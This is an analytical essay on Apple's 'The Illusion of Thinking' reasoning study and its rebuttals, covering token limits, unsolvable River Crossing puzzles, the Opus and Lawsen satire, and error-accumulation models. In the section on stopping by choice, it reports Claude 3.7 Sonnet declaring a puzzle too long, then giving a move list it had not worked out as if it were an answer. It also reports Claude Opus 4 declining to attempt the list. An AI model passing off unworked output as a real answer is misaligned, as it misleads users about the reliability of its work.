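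The evidence from the longer Tower of Hanoi puzzles is less clear. Models sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10. "The Illusion of Thinking" cites this as evidence of "fundamental inconsistencies" in how models apply a method. But a model that follows the right method and makes random errors would produce the same pattern, because its first error would sometimes come early in a large puzzle and late in a smaller one.

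### How the conclusions outgrew the results

The experiments show that these models stopped producing correct solutions once the puzzles passed a certain size. The paper's wording often goes further:

| What the team measured | How the paper describes it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy fell to near zero on the larger puzzles | Models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds" |
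| Traces became shorter near the collapse | The decline suggests "an inherent compute scaling limit" |
| A supplied algorithm did not raise the score on two puzzles | Models "fail to use explicit algorithms" |
| All the results together | Current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning" |

The word "generalizable" has some basis. A person who understands the Tower of Hanoi algorithm can solve it for any number of disks, and the models' success did not carry over from five disks to ten. But the test also measured execution, because the models had to write out the whole solution without a mistake. The team tested no people, so the models cannot be compared with a careful person writing out the 1,023 moves of the ten-disk puzzle by hand.

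The paper's largest generalization is from "these models" to "current approaches". The team varied the size of the puzzles, but they did not train a model differently, give it tools or follow one family of models as it improved. Without such experiments, they could not tell whether they had found a barrier or a limit that was still moving. The words "may be" do make the claim a suggestion rather than a finding.

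The title, "The Illusion of Thinking", is unhedged and fits the results less well than the paper's other claims. An illusion of thinking would be a trace that looks like reasoning but does not help. On medium-sized puzzles the traces did help, which the paper reports as one of its main findings.

Some of the wording later became milder. Shojaee and colleagues' original abstract, still on Apple's website, ends with "crucial questions about their true reasoning capabilities". A later version drops "crucial" and "true". In November 2025, before the team presented the paper at NeurIPS, Apple (2025) summarized it as raising questions about what these models can do "today", and added that the work might help make the models more capable.

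Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles are "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks" and may not represent real problems or ones that require a lot of knowledge. Most of their experiments used models they could reach only through the makers' online services, so they could not examine the models' internal workings. They also note that a simulator can check every step of a puzzle, which is often impossible in less structured work. The narrow range of tasks is a good reason not to draw conclusions about reasoning in general. Critics soon raised more specific objections, that the longest answers did not fit within the output limit and that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution.

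## The objection that answers were too long to write out

Within days of Apple's study, critics objected that it had tested how much text the models could produce rather than how well they could reason. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, and the models had to list every one. The critics argued that the models knew the method but either could not fit thousands of moves into one reply or chose not to write them all out. Simple arithmetic can show whether the moves would fit, but whether the models chose to stop depends on what they were doing when they failed.

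### How many tokens a solution takes

Apple's prompt asked models to write each move as three bracketed numbers for the disk, the peg it leaves and the peg it goes to. Lisan al Gaib, a pseudonymous critic, reran the test with Apple's prompts and found that each move takes about 10 tokens. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, quotes Lisan's point that the output limit also has to cover the reasoning trace. The Apple team had set that limit at 64,000 tokens for the Claude and DeepSeek models.

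| Disks | Moves | Tokens to list the moves once | Share of the 64,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,300 | 2% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,600 | 4% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,100 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,000 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 41,000 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 82,000 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 328,000 | 512% |

These models could not have given a correct answer in the required format for puzzles with 13 or more disks, however well they reasoned. The first version of the study went up to 20 disks, and writing out that answer would take about 10 million tokens. A score of zero on such a puzzle doesn't measure a model's reasoning.

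But accuracy collapsed well before the answers became too long to write out. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* points out that Claude got fewer than 80% of its seven-disk attempts right and almost none with eight disks. Listing the moves for eight disks takes only 4% of the output limit.

The practical limit is lower than 13 disks because the reply contains more than the final list. The prompt also told the models to write out the complete list for any solution they considered while reasoning, which means at least two copies, already too much for 12 disks. A careful model would also keep track of where every disk is. If writing each move and the resulting position takes 40 tokens, working through ten disks would use about 41,000 tokens and the final list another 10,000, which still fits, but eleven disks would not. Eight disks would take about 13,000 tokens in total,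 or a fifth of the limit, so the limit doesn't explain the collapse at eight even with this generous allowance.

In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models puzzles of up to eight disks, with a limit of 30,000 tokens. Accuracy collapsed even though no reply was cut off. They did not repeat their trials, so the exact size at which each model failed means little, but the output limit clearly did not cause the collapse.

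The explanation remained popular. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) calls it "widely held". After skimming Apple's paper, the software developer Simon Willison described the puzzles as getting harder until the models "run out of output tokens".

### Stopping by choice

A model might not work through every move even when it has plenty of room left to write. Lisan reported that above about seven disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped reasoning through the individual moves. It described the problem and the algorithm, then went straight to its answer.

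Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, saw much the same when repeating part of the study. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens to do by hand and gave the correct algorithm. It then produced an incorrect list of moves in the required format, without any working. The newer Claude Opus 4, which Chan tried in Anthropic's chatbot app, regularly refused to attempt the list.

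DeepSeek's R1 behaved similarly on a puzzle that takes more than 1,000 moves, according to the software engineer Sean Goedecke. *New Apple study challenges whether AI models truly "reason" through problems* recounts that R1 immediately called writing out all the moves by hand "impossible", then looked for a shortcut and failed to find one.

These observations offer a simple explanation for Apple's odd finding that reasoning traces get shorter on the hardest puzzles. A model that stops working through the moves will write less, whether or not it could have continued. Chan, quoted in The Decoder, thought the shorter traces were "if anything, evidence of good judgment".

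Training may have encouraged this behavior. Goedecke points out that developers trained reasoning models on mathematics and code, not on puzzles. Chan adds that working through an algorithm by hand for hundreds of steps would rarely help a model with a coding task. The economist Kevin Bryan suggests that developers also deliberately limit how long their models reason, to keep them from overthinking simple questions.

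Calling this good judgment is too generous, because Claude went on to write a list it had not worked out. It should have given the algorithm and said that a list written by hand would be unreliable. It was also wrong about the length, since a nine-disk list takes about 5,100 tokens.

A model that calls a task too long might also be unable to do it. To find out, someone would have to get the model to work through every move and see whether its accuracy rises. Neither Chan nor Lisan reported doing this with the full puzzle. Their replications show that Claude stopped trying to work out the moves on large puzzles, but not whether it could have solved them.

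Eight disks, where Claude almost always failed, is the hardest case for this explanation. Chan saw the behavior from nine disks up and Lisan from somewhere above seven, so it is unclear whether Claude was still working through the moves at eight. R1 still solved some eight-disk puzzles, so it had not stopped working through the moves altogether at that size.

### A joke that people cited as a refutation

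The best-known version of the length objection began as a joke. Alex Lawsen, who worked on AI governance at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, had Claude Opus 4 write a reply to Apple's study. The paper went online with the model listed as first author, "C. Opus". *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025) attributed the collapse mainly to output limits, rigid grading and River Crossing puzzles that had no solution.

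Many readers took the objection seriously. On 13 June 2025, 9to5Mac's *New paper pushes back on Apple's LLM 'reasoning collapse' study* called it a "detailed rebuttal". RCR Wireless' *Anthropic fires back* presented it as a reply from Anthropic, and its writer at first did not notice that the author listed under Anthropic was a language model. VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not* reported that asking for a program instead of a list had "eliminated the collapse entirely".

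Lawsen then explained that the reply was meant as satire. In Lawsen's account, which Kellogg quotes in *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral*, a researcher said that conference reviewers regularly see submissions of about this quality, and Lawsen concluded, "I'd messed up." The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, called the reply "an error-ridden joke" and complained that people were still sharing it as if it were convincing.

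Marcus was right about the errors, but a paper written as a joke can still contain valid points, so each of its arguments has to be judged separately. Refuting the joke paper does not prove Apple's conclusions.

The worst error was in the token estimate. The first version assumed that a model had to write out the full sequence of moves again at every step, with about five tokens per move. The number of tokens would then grow with the square of the number of moves:

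T(N) ≈ 5(2^N − 1)² + C

Here T(N) is the number of tokens for N disks and C is a constant. The assumption probably came from misreading Apple's prompt, which asks for a complete list of moves for each solution the model considers, not after each move. By this formula, a seven-disk solution needs at least 81,000 tokens, which is over the 64,000-token limit, yet Claude had solved most of its seven-disk puzzles. The paper also miscalculated the most disks that would fit within the limit, giving seven or eight when its own formula allows only six.

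The mistake put the output limit almost exactly where the models' accuracy had collapsed, which made the limit seem to explain the collapse completely. 9to5Mac therefore told its readers that models were already reaching their token limits at eight disks.

In version 2, Lawsen replaced the formula with an estimate of about 10 tokens per move, which puts the limit at 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen also conceded that the collapse comes well before that limit and explained the old error in an appendix. After that correction, the Tower of Hanoi argument relied on the idea that models stop early by choice.

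Su and colleagues repeated the old formula in October 2025, after the correction, although their own experiment contradicts it. The formula predicts that eight disks would take about 325,000 tokens, but none of their models ran out of room with a limit of 30,000. They noticed that the models had used fewer tokens than predicted, but kept the formula in the paper.

Opus and Lawsen support the claim that models stop by choice with one model reply that Lisan had posted on Twitter. It said that the pattern continues, "but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Sukhareva (2025), an AI expert at Siemens, objects in *Thinking about 'the illusion of thinking'* that a single social media post is anecdotal, and that even the engineer who posted it did not fully endorse the conclusion. Sukhareva is right that one reply is thin evidence. The fuller observations by Chan and Lisan support the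 claim better than anything in the joke paper.

Lawsen's complaint about grading is sound. A program that checks only a list of moves cannot distinguish a model that is unable to finish from one that decides not to. Apple's program deleted any comments inside a list before grading it, so a note that the pattern continues could have been removed, leaving what looked like an ordinary wrong answer. The replies that Apple excluded because of their format may also have included open refusals, and the paper does not report how many there were.

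### Solving 15 disks with a program

Opus and Lawsen also asked models to write a function in the programming language Lua that would print the solution for 15 disks. They report "very high accuracy" and say that each answer took fewer than 5,000 tokens, compared with 328,000 for the full list of moves.

The paper does not report how many attempts the models made or how many succeeded, and according to a footnote, there were too few attempts for a reliable statistical result. It describes the models as the ones Apple had tested, but only one of the four, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was in Apple's study. The basic finding is still believable, because the program is only a few lines long and Chan also found that current models could easily write it.

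VentureBeat's claim that this "eliminated the collapse" is wrong, because the number of disks is just an input to the program, which is no harder to write for 15 disks than for three. Writing the function correctly shows that a model knows the method, but not that it can carry it out for hundreds of moves, which is where the models Apple tested failed.

Sukhareva doubts that the program shows even that much understanding, because a model may recognize the puzzle and reproduce code it has seen before. Shojaee and colleagues argue similarly in the revised version of their paper when they explain why they did not let the models use tools such as a programming environment. They write that the solutions are well known and probably in the training data, so a correct program would not show whether the model understands the problem. They compare the models to a student who complains about solving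 integrals by hand in an exam when software could do it instantly. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to know whether the student understands the method.

This is a good reason to exclude tools from a test of what a model can do by itself, but it also undermines Tower of Hanoi as a test of reasoning. If the models probably remember the algorithm, writing out the moves mostly tests execution, and a slip while applying the right method doesn't show that a model failed to understand the problem.

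Shojaee and colleagues also ask how a model that cannot reliably carry out steps in sequence could be expected to write complex code. Claude could write a program that produces the moves for ten disks, even though it could not list them itself. This program is not complex, but it shows that a model can write code for a procedure it cannot carry out.

Chan's objection to excluding tools was more practical. Chatbots such as ChatGPT can already run code, so Chan asked why anyone should judge the language model separately from the system people use. Someone deciding whether to trust an AI system with a task needs to judge the whole system. But Apple asked about the model alone, and success with a code interpreter does not show what the model can do without one.

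A more informative test would have the model write a program to solve an unfamiliar puzzle, so that it could not reproduce a standard solution. Shojaee and colleagues come close to suggesting this when they write that tools become valuable when the code for a problem is unknown and the model has to develop it. Neither they nor Lawsen ran such a test.

### Apple's replies on length and sampling

Shojaee and colleagues answer the main criticisms in an appendix to the revised paper. On length, they point to where the first mistakes occur. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically comes around move 40 of 255, although another passage gives the figure as around 50. A model that goes wrong at move 40 has written only about 400 tokens of its list, so it has not reached its output limit.

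That settles the question of the output limit, but it does not show that the models were working through the moves. A model that writes a list without keeping track of the disks would also make an early mistake. This possibility fits another of Apple's findings, that with eight or more disks, models without reasoning sometimes got further before their first mistake than their reasoning counterparts did. Shojaee and colleagues argue from this that the failures are not simply due to too little room or computation. But if the reasoning models had stopped working through the moves, they would have had no advantage at these sizes. Stopping sooner on larger puzzles might also explain why Claude sometimes made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with 10.

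The reasoning traces of Claude and R1 could help decide between these explanations. The team could have counted how often each model worked through the moves before answering, but reported no such count.

The team also removed all puzzles with more than 12 disks, accepting the critics' arithmetic for the largest sizes. They kept the 12-disk puzzle, even though writing its solution once in the trace and once in the answer would take about 82,000 tokens. Removing the larger puzzles barely affects the main result, because the models' accuracy had already collapsed at eight or nine disks.

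Some critics had blamed the collapse on sampling, the partly random choice of each token. Apple responded by rerunning R1 with the randomness turned off, and accuracy still collapsed. In Blocks World with four blocks, R1 solved 44.1% of attempts with sampling but collapsed without it.

The rerun is good evidence against the critics' explanation, but weaker than it looks. Without randomness, the most likely token can still be wrong, and repeated attempts at the same puzzle are nearly identical. If R1 fails the four-block puzzle once, it will fail in much the same way every time, so the researchers learn little more from 25 attempts than from one. This could explain how a success rate of 44.1% turned into a collapse even if R1 was no worse at the puzzle on average. The team also ran this test only on R1.

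Apple's best reply is that models also collapsed on puzzles with short solutions. They failed on Checker Jumping with four checkers of each color, which takes 24 moves, and on River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. At about 10 tokens per move, the Checker Jumping solution would be around 240 tokens. The output limit cannot explain those failures, and it is hard to see why a model would decline to write out a list that short.

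## The River Crossing puzzles that had no solution

Some of the River Crossing puzzles had a different flaw. Six or more pairs of actors and agents cannot cross in a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues apparently set such puzzles in the first version of their study and counted every attempt as a failure.

### How two pairs cross

Call the actors a and b and their agents A and B. All four start on the left bank, and the boat holds two. An actor may not be with the other actor's agent, on a bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. Five crossings are enough:

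| Crossing | In the boat | Left bank afterwards | Right bank afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, to the right | b, B | a, A | b, B |
| 2, to the left | B | a, A, B | b |
| 3, to the right | A, B | a | b, A, B |
| 4, to the left | A | a, A | b, B |
| 5, to the right | a, A | nobody | a, b, A, B |

After the first crossing, someone has to row back. If b did, b would be on the left bank with A while B was on the right, which the rule forbids, so B has to row back. On the third crossing, a and A cannot go together, because A would then meet b without B. Nor can a and B share the boat without A. Sending a alone is legal, but an actor would then have to bring the boat straight back. Only sending both agents across makes progress.

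### Why six pairs cannot cross in a boat for three

A puzzle with N pairs and a boat with k seats, where k is at least 2, has a solution if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1.

| Seats | Most pairs that can cross |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 4 or more | Any number |

Efimova (2018), in *River Crossing Problems*, proves that boats with two or three seats cannot take more pairs across. When there are agents on both banks, every actor is on the same bank as some agent, so the actor's own agent must be there too, and everyone is in complete pairs. These boats can carry only one complete pair, and a pair then has to bring the boat back, so the trips make no net progress.

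Sending some actors first and then moving the agents together gets around this. With three seats, three agents can join their three actors on the right bank. One pair brings the boat back, leaving two pairs there. The only useful next crossing takes all the remaining agents at once. If there were five pairs to begin with, the three remaining agents fit in the boat, but with six pairs there are four left, one too many. In general, with k seats, k − 1 pairs stay on the right bank and at most k agents can follow, so the number of pairs N cannot exceed (k − 1) + k = 2k − 1.

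This limit was well known. The puzzle dates from about 800 AD and was first about friends and their sisters, then about couples with jealous husbands. Efimova notes that Luca Pacioli knew in the early 16th century that four or five couples need a boat for three. She also shows that the more famous version, with missionaries and cannibals, has a solution exactly when the couples' puzzle does. The computer scientist John McCarthy discussed variants of the missionaries puzzle in 1998. *LLM+AL* (2025), which uses those variants to test language models, notes that with a boat for three, five missionaries and five cannibals can cross, "but not six". Shojaee and colleagues themselves describe River Crossing as a generalization of the missionaries puzzle.

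### A search that would have found the problem

A short program could also have caught the mistake. Each person can be on either bank, and so can the boat, which gives 2^(2N+1) arrangements for N pairs, as Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) note in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. For six pairs that is 2^13, or 8,192. The program would work like this:

1. Put the starting arrangement on a list.
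2. For each arrangement on the list, try every group that could get into the boat.
3. If the crossing is legal and leads to a new arrangement, add that to the list.
4. Stop when nothing new turns up. If the list does not include everyone on the right bank, the puzzle has no solution.

An ordinary computer can do this almost instantly. With six pairs and three seats, the list would stop at 188 arrangements. These reduce to the 17 in Efimova's proof if one tracks only the number of actors and agents on each bank and the boat's position. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) extended Apple's puzzle, checked which versions were solvable before any testing, and found the same limits.

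### How the scoring turned impossible puzzles into failures

Apple's simulator accepted an answer only if every crossing was legal and everyone reached the far bank. No list of crossings can meet both conditions with six pairs and a boat that holds three people, so every model was certain to score zero on that puzzle.

A model that noticed a puzzle was unsolvable could not score either. The prompt asked "How should they cross the river?" and required a complete list of moves. A reply that the crossing was impossible would have been marked wrong or excluded from the results for ignoring the format. PlanBench's researchers had also given o1-preview unsolvable problems, but deliberately, and they gave it credit for recognizing them. Opus and Lawsen's joke paper was right about this flaw in Apple's scoring.

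The flaw affected more than the accuracy results. Shojaee and colleagues also charted where in a solution the models first went wrong, combining puzzles of all sizes. For River Crossing, such a chart would mix solvable puzzles with impossible ones, where any answer must eventually break a rule or stop short of the goal. A short reasoning trace on an impossible puzzle also does not show that the model gave up too early.

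### What Apple wrote about the boat

It is not quite certain that the team set impossible puzzles, because the first version of the paper described the boat in two ways. The main text gave it two seats for two or three pairs and three seats "for larger number of pairs". The appendix limited the three-seat boat to puzzles with at most five pairs, which suggests that its writer knew about the limit. If the team used four seats for six or more pairs, those puzzles were solvable and the zero scores were real failures.

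The main text is probably right about the boat size. It gives the size the team used, while the appendix gives only the typical size, and neither mentions a larger boat for six or more pairs. When critics raised the problem, Shojaee and colleagues did not say they had used a four-seat boat. They removed all puzzles with six or more pairs from the revised paper, explaining that "the puzzle dynamics shift considerably" with that many pairs because the best boat then has four seats. That explanation only indirectly acknowledges that the removed puzzles had no solution.

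They correctly add that a boat for four makes the puzzle less suitable for testing planning. One pair can ferry the others across, one pair at a time. Everyone stays in complete pairs, so the rule about agents never prevents a crossing.

### The failures with three pairs

Most of the models had already collapsed at three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 crossings, so the impossible puzzles do not explain that collapse. Sukhareva, who defends Apple's study in *On Illusion of Thinking*, calls River Crossing the study's biggest weakness but points out that accuracy crashes before the impossible puzzles begin.

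A model could solve the three-pair puzzle in many ways. Efimova counts 486 shortest solutions, although many differ only in which pair is which, and the simulator would also have accepted longer ones.

Three pairs are still much harder than two. If the only limit were the size of the boat, six people could cross in nine crossings, because the first takes two people over and each round trip after that adds one. The rule about agents means that a whole pair must come back at one point, which adds two crossings. In the solution that Efimova prints, the pair comes back on the sixth crossing.

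Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually went wrong after about four crossings, so that trap cannot have been its main problem. Its failure at three pairs is therefore good evidence that it had trouble following the rule, as it did in the two-pair trace, where it rejected legal moves and accepted an illegal one.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable puzzles

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the River Crossing test without the impossible puzzles. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly the same prompts Apple used. The puzzles had 2 to 100 pairs and boats that held two, three or four people, and each combination was run ten times.

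Gemini had little trouble with the puzzles that used a two-seat boat, although the models Apple tested had mostly failed with three pairs. It also reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. The hardest puzzles had a three-seat boat and four or, especially, five pairs. Gemini used the most tokens on these and solved them least often.

The result with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds. Ferrying N pairs across with four seats takes 2N − 3 crossings, or 197 for 100 pairs, and every round trip follows the same pattern. Writing them all out without a mistake is a feat of execution, and it shows that a reasoning model can get a long answer right, but once the model has found the pattern there is nothing left to plan. Five pairs with three seats can cross in only 11 crossings, but the rule forces them to use one particular sequence, in which three agents cross, a pair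 returns, and the three agents then on the left bank cross together, filling every seat.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues explain the difficulty of five pairs differently. They suggest that larger groups with a three-seat boat have more solutions, so one is easier to find. This contradicts their own solvability rule, under which those groups have no solution.

Their summary also claims too much in saying that Apple's River Crossing failures "hinge upon testing unsolvable configurations". The models Apple tested also failed with three pairs, which is solvable, and the rerun used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Apple had not tested. To show that the impossible puzzles caused the failures, the researchers would have needed evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet or R1 did well on the solvable ones, and Apple's results show that they mostly did not. The rerun does show that not all reasoning models in 2025 failed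 at three pairs.

### What happens when the puzzle has its usual name

Apple's prompt described the puzzle with actors and agents, which is not the version most people know. Lawrence Chan, who had also repeated part of the Tower of Hanoi test, reported that models do much better with three pairs when the prompt calls the puzzle "jealous husbands" or "missionaries and cannibals". He also noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a correct final answer after a reasoning trace that had not reached one. These answers most likely came from solutions memorized in training.

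This supports part of the skeptics' case. As with Mystery Blocksworld, a change of wording that left the logic much the same made a large difference. But Chan gave no success rates, and memory may not be the only reason for the difference. The familiar story could also make the rule that Claude kept getting wrong easier to follow, though that would not explain the correct answers at the end of failed traces.

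The effect of the name also complicates Apple's explanation. Shojaee and colleagues had suggested that models fail at three pairs because solutions for more than two are "scarce on the web". Chan found plenty under other names, including on Wikipedia. The models apparently made poor use of these examples when the prompt was about actors and agents.

Familiarity with a puzzle can also hurt a model's performance. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) altered a puzzle about four people whose boat carries 100 kg, raising the limit to 300 kg. The people and their supplies weigh 290 kg, so one trip is enough. Claude 3.5 added up the weights correctly and said the total was within the limit, but still planned five trips. It was not trained as a reasoning model, and such training seems to help. On the 149 puzzles in *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), which tests how familiar puzzles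 mislead models, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 got 89 right and its ordinary model GPT-4o got 44.

By 2026 at least one model had mostly overcome the problem. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tests models on well-known riddles and on altered versions that contain no trick. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 96.8% on the originals to 48.3% on the altered versions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell only from 97.8% to 91.1%. The other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, still often answered as if the altered riddles contained a trick.

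### The claim about following rules

In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues rely on the three-pair puzzle to conclude that current leading reasoning models may have "limited capability for constraint verification and satisfaction while planning". The evidence supports this for most of the models they tested, at least when the puzzle is about actors and agents. But Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve the same puzzle, so the claim was already too broad in 2025 as a description of leading reasoning models in general. Gemini's trouble with five pairs and three seats is better evidence of a wider weakness in planning under strict rules, though it comes from ten attempts by a single model.

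## Whether failure on long puzzles shows a limit of reasoning

Most of Apple's main result holds even after excluding the impossible River Crossing puzzles and the answers that were too long to fit. Reasoning models that solved small puzzles still failed Tower of Hanoi at eight or nine disks, where listing the moves takes only a few thousand tokens. The models may have known the method but made a mistake along the way, or they may never have learned a procedure that works for any number of disks. Several groups have since run experiments that help distinguish these explanations.

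### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each move right with the same probability, whatever happened before. This is its chance of getting every move right:

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% | 66% |

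A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve most five-disk puzzles and almost no eight-disk ones, even though it is equally accurate per move on both. Schaeffer and colleagues used the same argument in 2023 to challenge claims that models gain abilities suddenly. It also weakens the skeptical finding, because a sudden fall in an all-or-nothing score is weak evidence that a model has reached the limit of an ability, just as a sudden rise is weak evidence that it has gained one.

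In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the formula for the length of task a model can complete. If p is the accuracy per step, the longest task it finishes with probability s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a 50% chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. A gain of 0.09 percentage points, from 99.9% to 99.99%, makes the achievable task ten times longer. Counting disks in Tower of Hanoi hides most of this progress, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves and a tenfold gain in length therefore adds only about three disks.

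### Why a constant error rate is too simple

Some of Apple's results fit a constant error rate. R1's success rate of 18.2% with eight disks implies an accuracy of about 99.3% per move. With that accuracy, R1 would solve nine disks about 3% of the time, so its failure in all 25 attempts is unsurprising.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results don't fit a constant error rate per move, because it solved almost none of the eight-disk puzzles. If it solved three-quarters of the seven-disk puzzles, a constant error rate would have let it solve more than half of the eight-disk ones. Even a 50% success rate at seven disks would have meant 25% at eight.

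The moves themselves had not become harder. The shortest solution for ten disks begins with the complete solution for eight, because the eight smallest disks have to reach the third peg before the ninth can move. The 12-disk solution likewise begins with the ten-disk one. So when Claude made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with ten, it failed on a move it had made correctly in the ten-disk puzzle. Chance can explain single cases, but a general drop in accuracy on larger puzzles needs another cause, such as Claude's tendency to stop working through the moves.

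Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, looked for a formula that fits better. They asked R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle, usually 200 times for each value of c. They numbered the disks in random order so that a memorized solution would not work. The prompt also explained how to choose the disk for each move by writing the move's number in binary and finding the last 1. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary, where the last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Although the models did not have to work out a method themselves, their accuracy still collapsed as c grew.

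The two researchers found that a constant error rate described such results poorly. Their formula assumes that a model draws slightly on the wrong parts of the preceding text, and that it writes a wrong token once these inaccuracies add up past a threshold. Its two adjustable numbers are r, which reflects the amount of noise, and q, which is roughly the number of ways the model could plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, the accuracy is 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). The next table compares this with a constant error rate, with both set to give 50% accuracy at 100 moves.

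| Moves | Constant error rate | Raju and Netrapalli's formula (q = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | almost 100% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | 4% |

Under this formula, a model's accuracy stays nearly perfect for longer and then falls faster, which looks more like what Apple saw. The fall is still less steep than Claude's, since the formula predicts that a model that solved three-quarters of the seven-disk puzzles would solve 29% of the eight-disk ones.

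Raju and Netrapalli take the good fit as evidence that the collapse comes from many small random errors rather than a failure of reasoning. The shuffled labels and the supplied rule make that plausible. But the fit shows only that accuracy falls in the expected way, and other causes could produce a similar curve.

They also tried the formula on seven other tasks, including addition and multiplication. For multiplication, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash write the numbers as polynomials, which labels each digit with its place. Flash then did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt, so much of the difficulty was apparently in keeping track of the digits.

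One result supports the skeptics. The formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on ordinary addition at all, because that accuracy changed erratically with the length of the numbers. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model used different methods for different lengths. When the prompt made it follow one digit-by-digit method, the formula fitted again. If they are right, a model can add long numbers quite well without using a single general method.

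### When the plan is supplied

Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which bad planning could not cause failure. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns numbers from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. But when Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group tested, answered without writing out its steps, it had made a mistake by turn 15 in more than half of its runs.

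Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. This could have been because the text was getting longer, or because it now contained the model's own mistakes. To find out, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and controlled how many were wrong. When the earlier answers were all correct, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. They did worse as the number of errors increased. This makes sense because language models are trained to continue text in keeping with what came before, so earlier mistakes make another mistake more likely.

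The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models wrote out their working before each answer. At turn 100, they were as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to imitate the preceding text, or, because the setup deleted their reasoning from earlier turns, they may have worked out each turn afresh.

This makes it harder to attribute Apple's results to earlier errors causing later ones, because the models whose accuracy collapsed included reasoning models. However, Apple's models wrote all their moves in one reply, with no fresh start between moves, and the experiment with altered histories did not cover that situation.

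Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in one reply while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. Large models that answered without writing out any steps could add no more than six. Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120, Grok 4 could add 384, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and GPT-5 could add 2,176. All the models had the same plan and the same information, so the differences are in how reliably they carried out the plan. Adding is more forgiving than Tower of Hanoi, because a model can add the numbers in any order or in batches, while each move in the puzzle depends on the one before. Each extra disk also roughly doubles the number of moves, so GPT-5's eighteenfold lead over Gemini would allow only about four more disks.

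The paper's argument about Apple's own experiment is weaker. The paper claims that the models must have had the correct plan because they followed it for many moves before going wrong, but a model that had memorized the opening of a common solution would do the same.

### Asking for a few moves at a time

If the length of the answer is the problem, shorter answers should help. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, describes a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved Tower of Hanoi in stages. Each prompt gave the model the current position and asked for a fixed number of moves, and the next prompt started from the resulting position. The researchers ran each puzzle size, from three to ten disks, ten times. The model succeeded less often as disks were added, and it failed consistently from about eight disks.

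They conclude that the difficulty lies in the structure of the puzzle and not in the length of the output. The experiment does show that the output limit was not the obstacle, but the claim about structure is too strong. Although the staged version asks for less text at a time, an eight-disk puzzle still needs 255 moves in total, and nothing in the setup catches mistakes, so small errors would add up almost as before.

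In a second version, two copies of Gemini took turns, and each had to work out the position from the other's latest moves. They began to struggle at four disks, which takes 15 moves to solve. In most trials they made no illegal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

Su and colleagues saw similar loops when they let models move one disk at a time with a tool. The tool blocked illegal moves and reported the new position after each legal one, so the models did not have to keep track of the disks. With the tool, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, both used without reasoning, collapsed on smaller puzzles than they did when writing the whole solution at once. With eight disks, when a model returned to an earlier position, it continued the same way as on a previous visit about 40% of the time.

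Simple slips do not explain this behavior well. Every legal position in Tower of Hanoi can be solved, so a wrong but legal move only adds moves to the solution. A solver who understands why the method works can continue from any legal position, while one who knows only the standard sequence cannot recover from a single deviation. The loops suggest that these models were closer to knowing only the sequence.

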